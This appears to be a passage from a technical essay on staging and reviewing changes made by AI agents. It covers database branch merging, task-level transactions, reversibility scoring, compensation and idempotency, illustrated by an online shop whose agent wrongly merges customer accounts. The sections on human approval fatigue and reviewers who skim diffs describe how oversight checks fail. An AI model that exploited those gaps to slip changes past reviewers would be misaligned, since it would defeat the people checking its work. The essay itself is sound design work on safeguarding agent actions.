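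Customers keep ordering while a reviewer reads the diff, so the shop has to merge the branch into the live table rather than replace the table with it. For each row, let *b* be its contents when the branch began, *l* its contents in the live database now, and *a* its contents in the agent's branch. A deleted row counts as empty.

- If *a* = *b*, the agent left the row alone, so the merge keeps *l*.
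- If *l* = *b*, only the agent changed the row, so the merge takes *a*.
- If *a* = *l*, both sides made the same change.
- Otherwise, the two sides conflict.

Git4Data can handle a conflict by canceling the whole merge, keeping the live row, or taking the agent's row. Suppose an agent combines a customer's two accounts in its branch by moving the second account's orders to the first and deleting the second. During the review, the customer changes the email address on the second account. Keeping the live row leaves her with a second account whose old orders are now in the first. Taking the agent's row deletes the second account and her new email address. Either choice can corrupt data without raising an error, so canceling is safest, even though someone must then redo the work for that customer.

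The merge can also go wrong when there is no conflict. The 400 customer rows that the agent deleted in its branch stay live during the review, and at the average rate those customers place about 80 orders a day. The new orders and the deletions affect different rows, so the merge accepts both. After a one-day review, it could leave about 80 orders pointing to customers who are no longer in the database. Gou and colleagues describe the problem of separate changes that together break a rule as unsolved. The shop should test its invariants on the merged result before committing it, because the branch would pass those tests on its own.

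Stale values are harder to catch because the merge compares what the two sides wrote, but not what the agent read. If the agent raises a credit limit because of a bank reference, and the bank withdraws the reference during the review, no row has changed on both sides, so the merge finds no conflict. Staging makes this error more likely because it extends the time between reading and writing from minutes to the length of the review.

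An ordinary transaction also hides changes until it commits, but it suits jobs that last seconds. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) notes that a long transaction forces the database to keep old versions of rows and cannot merge separate lines of work. The paper tested six ways of branching a database on five demanding workloads, and none completed all five within two hours. Of the products it compared, only Dolt fully supported both comparing and merging branches, and Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated.

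One of the workloads had 1,000 workers branching at once, far more than the shop needs for its merges. But *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at the database company Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often.

Branching the database may not be enough, because the agent's other programs also hold data. A complete branch has to include everything the session depends on. In an example from *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), an agent has loaded details of a database into a running Python program. The program keeps outdated details if only the database is branched, and its trial changes reach the shared database if only the program is.

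### Transactions for whole tasks

Three systems group an agent's steps into larger units that can succeed or fail together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to any earlier point in its task. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes ACID-Agent, which checks each step of a data analysis before keeping it.

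| | What it saves | When changes take effect | What it restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | Local changes and outgoing actions, both held apart | After checks on the whole task, plus approval where required | Local files as they were before the task |
| AgentRewind | The agent's context and files at each model call | Immediately | Context and files from a chosen call |
| ACID-Agent | Code, results and notes from each accepted step | After the step passes its checks | The state after the last accepted step |

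Cordon also records which results each action drew on. If an agent reads a log containing a password, summarizes it and prepares a message, Cordon can connect the message to the log even if the summary never quotes the password. In 45 tasks designed to end in harm, an ordinary agent took the harmful action every time. Cordon stopped all 45 of these actions, while checks based on existing defenses stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built the tasks around risks that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score shows the design works, but not how often it would miss real mistakes.

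In one of the tasks, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted far too many files. Cordon counted the staged deletions and canceled the task. A similar limit could stop the shop's agent from deleting 400 customer records, but it would also block those deletions if every merge were correct.

When every request was approved, the average task time rose 22.7%, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. Chen and colleagues also report savings of 25% to 28%, but those figures exclude the wait for approval. A preset policy handled the approvals, and a person would need far longer than the roughly six seconds added here to read 400 merges. Undoing a failed task's local changes took about 4 milliseconds. On two sets of harmless tasks, Cordon made no clear difference to the success rate.

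AgentRewind has no commit step. The agent decides when it is stuck, chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the files and context from that point and adds the note. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Starting over with notes from earlier attempts reached 78.0%. When AgentRewind restored the context but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding, probably because the agent's memory no longer matched its files. Zhuang and colleagues give no figures for the added time or storage.

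In one example of silent corruption, an agent had to catalog a set of images, including six deliberately broken ones used for testing. It ran the catalog program with the wrong setting, which replaced the broken files with valid images. Without rewinding, the agent made six new broken files. The software correctly rejected them, but their contents did not match the originals. With rewinding, the agent restored the originals and used the right setting.

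However, after every failed submission, a hidden checker reported to the agent which requirement it had missed. The shop's agent would have had no such sign that 12 merges were wrong, and so no reason to revisit them.

ACID-Agent looks for mistakes itself. It explores the data, writes code for one step, runs it and checks the result. If the check fails, it discards the attempt, including the agent's memory of it, and tries again up to twice. One of the checks uses a small language model to measure how strongly the code depends on what the agent found in the data. If the model gives the code's *n* tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its confidence is

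confidence = exp[(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*]

The system calculates the confidence with and without the agent's findings. If the findings barely raise it, the code might not be based on them, and the agent has to try again.

On 104 data analysis tasks, ACID-Agent scored 74.6 and Claude Code scored 64.0, both using Qwen3.5. ACID-Agent took more than twice as many coding steps and cost 10 cents per task, compared with 8 cents for Claude Code. With a stronger model, GLM-5.2, ACID-Agent's lead shrank to 3.2 points, and it cost 61 cents per task, compared with 12 cents for Claude Code. In a smaller test on one subject area, ACID-Agent's score fell from 90.0 to 78.3 when failed attempts stayed in the files and memory.

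This check could fail in cases like the shop's. If the agent finds 400 pairs of matching names while exploring, code that merges by name follows closely from the findings and could pass. Sun and colleagues also did not test outgoing actions.

### Emails, payments and other outside effects

Some actions are easy to reverse, some can only be offset, and some are permanent. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) grades each action before the agent takes it. A person who knows the business writes down which actions can undo which others and gives each a score from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1. A partial one, such as canceling a booking for a fee, loses points for what the customer cannot get back. An action that cannot be undone scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.8.

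Blocking actions with POLAR raised the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. The gains were largest for weaker models in a simulated airline, and stronger models often scored lower. The scores measure only completed tasks, so blocking may have prevented some damage that they don't show. Instead of blocking actions, the shop could use the grades to decide which ones to hold for review.

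For actions that can only be offset, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987. A saga splits a long job into steps *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, each a transaction of its own. Each step has a compensation, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, which is a new action that offsets it. If the step after *T*ₖ fails, the system runs

*C*ₖ, *C*ₖ₋₁, …, *C*₁

Suppose the shop charges a customer $40 for a garden chair, reserves the chair and then fails to find a courier. It releases the chair and refunds the $40. The customer's bank statement still shows a charge and a refund, and another customer may have seen the chair listed as sold out in the meantime. Compensation therefore leaves the shop in an acceptable state that differs from its original one.

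A saga starts compensating when a step fails, but all 12 of the shop's wrong merges completed without failing, so three days later someone has to decide how to offset each consequence. The shop can send both Maria Garcias a corrected statement and an apology, but the first will still know what the second bought.

Holding such messages back is better. Cordon queues each outgoing action with its recipient, contents and the results it drew on, and sends it only after the task commits. This prevents an agent from emailing customers about merges that a reviewer then rejects. Queuing doesn't work when the agent needs a reply to continue, such as a courier's tracking number.

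A queue also covers only the actions that go through it. The wrong statements came from the shop's nightly job, which ran on live data after the merge. The shop could hold all its statements for *H* days, but that would stop the wrong ones only if the detection delay *D* satisfies

*D* < *H*

Holding the statements could also increase *D*, because the shop learned of the error from a customer who had read one. The delay helps only if someone checks the data before the statements go out.

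Many services accept an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request so that it doesn't take effect twice if repeated. The service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without carrying out the request again. An agent that loses the reply to a $40 charge can then safely resend the request with the same key.

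Restoring an agent to an earlier point can defeat this protection, because the agent forgets that it made the payment and may send it again with a new label. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) saw a duplicate in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without. They also surveyed 12 widely used agent frameworks and products and found user reports of repeated actions or related problems for every one. None guaranteed that an outside action would happen exactly once. The survey collected complaints, so it shows the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs.

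AgentRewind avoids part of the problem by reading the results of earlier steps from its log instead of repeating them. But it cannot unsend an email sent after the chosen point, and the agent may send it again. Zheng and colleagues propose recording every irreversible action outside the agent and having a language model compare new requests with the record. They have not built this, and the language model could make mistakes too.

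The shop could solve simple cases by having its own software create the labels from facts that don't change, such as "refund for order 88". A restored agent's request would then get the same label however the agent worded it. A second legitimate refund for order 88 would need a different label.

### When reviewers approve without reading

The main objection to staging is that silent corruption also looks right in the diff. A line that merges customer 7315 into customer 1042, two different people named Maria Garcia, looks like the lines for the 388 correct merges. A reviewer who has approved 100 good merges in a row has little reason to read the next one closely.

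Security researchers call this approval fatigue. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user had let the agent act without asking, which the researchers say users do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. The reports cover only problems, so they can't show how much harm approval prevents elsewhere, but they give little reason to require approval for every command.

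Reviewing the final diff once means fewer interruptions, and the reviewer sees the effects instead of the commands. There may still be too much to read. At ten minutes per merge, the shop's list would take 67 hours, and a reviewer with only an afternoon will skim it.

There is little direct evidence on how well people review staged changes. The tests of YoloFS and Cordon used a program or a preset policy in place of the user, and AgentRewind and ACID-Agent leave the decision to the agent. If reviewers caught 57% of errors, the average for software inspections, about 5 of the 12 wrong merges would still reach the live data, and all 12 would if the reviewers approved everything.

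The reviewer is more likely to catch wrong merges if the shop asks about fewer of them and shows better evidence. If a program accepted merges between accounts with the same address and left 52 for a person, including all 12 wrong ones, the review would take about nine hours. Nearly one in four of those merges would be wrong, compared with one in 33 on the full list, so the reviewer would have more reason to keep paying attention. Each entry should show the payment cards and delivery addresses, and the shop could plant a few errors to check whether the reviewer is reading the entries.

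### What staging stops and what it only delays

Whether staging stops a mistake depends on whether the diff, or something the reviewer compares it with, reveals the mistake.

| Mistake | Effect of staging |
|---|---|
| Canceling a whole series of meetings instead of one | Stops it if someone compares the diff with the request |
| Changing 12 layers to 16 while fixing a citation | Stops it if someone reads the diff |
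| Deleting source files while running a formatter | Usually stops it, since the deletion is easy to see |
| Adding a false bank fee to balance the books | Delays it unless someone checks the bank statement |
| Merging two people with the same name | Delays it unless someone checks other evidence |
| Entering a wrong address in the right field | Delays it unless someone has the right address |
| Acting on a value that has since changed | Can make it more likely |
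| Reading a password | None; only a permission check beforehand helps |

A delay is still useful if the shop uses it to run slow checks, take a random sample or ask a customer. A mistake found at that stage can be undone without loss. But on each day of the delay, the shop receives about 80 orders for accounts that the agent has selected for deletion.

Smaller batches reduce that problem. A reviewer could check 20 merges in a little over three hours, and in that time the 20 deleted accounts would receive less than one new order on average. The whole job would take just as long, but if the first batch contained a wrong merge, the shop could correct the matching rule before the agent started the next one.
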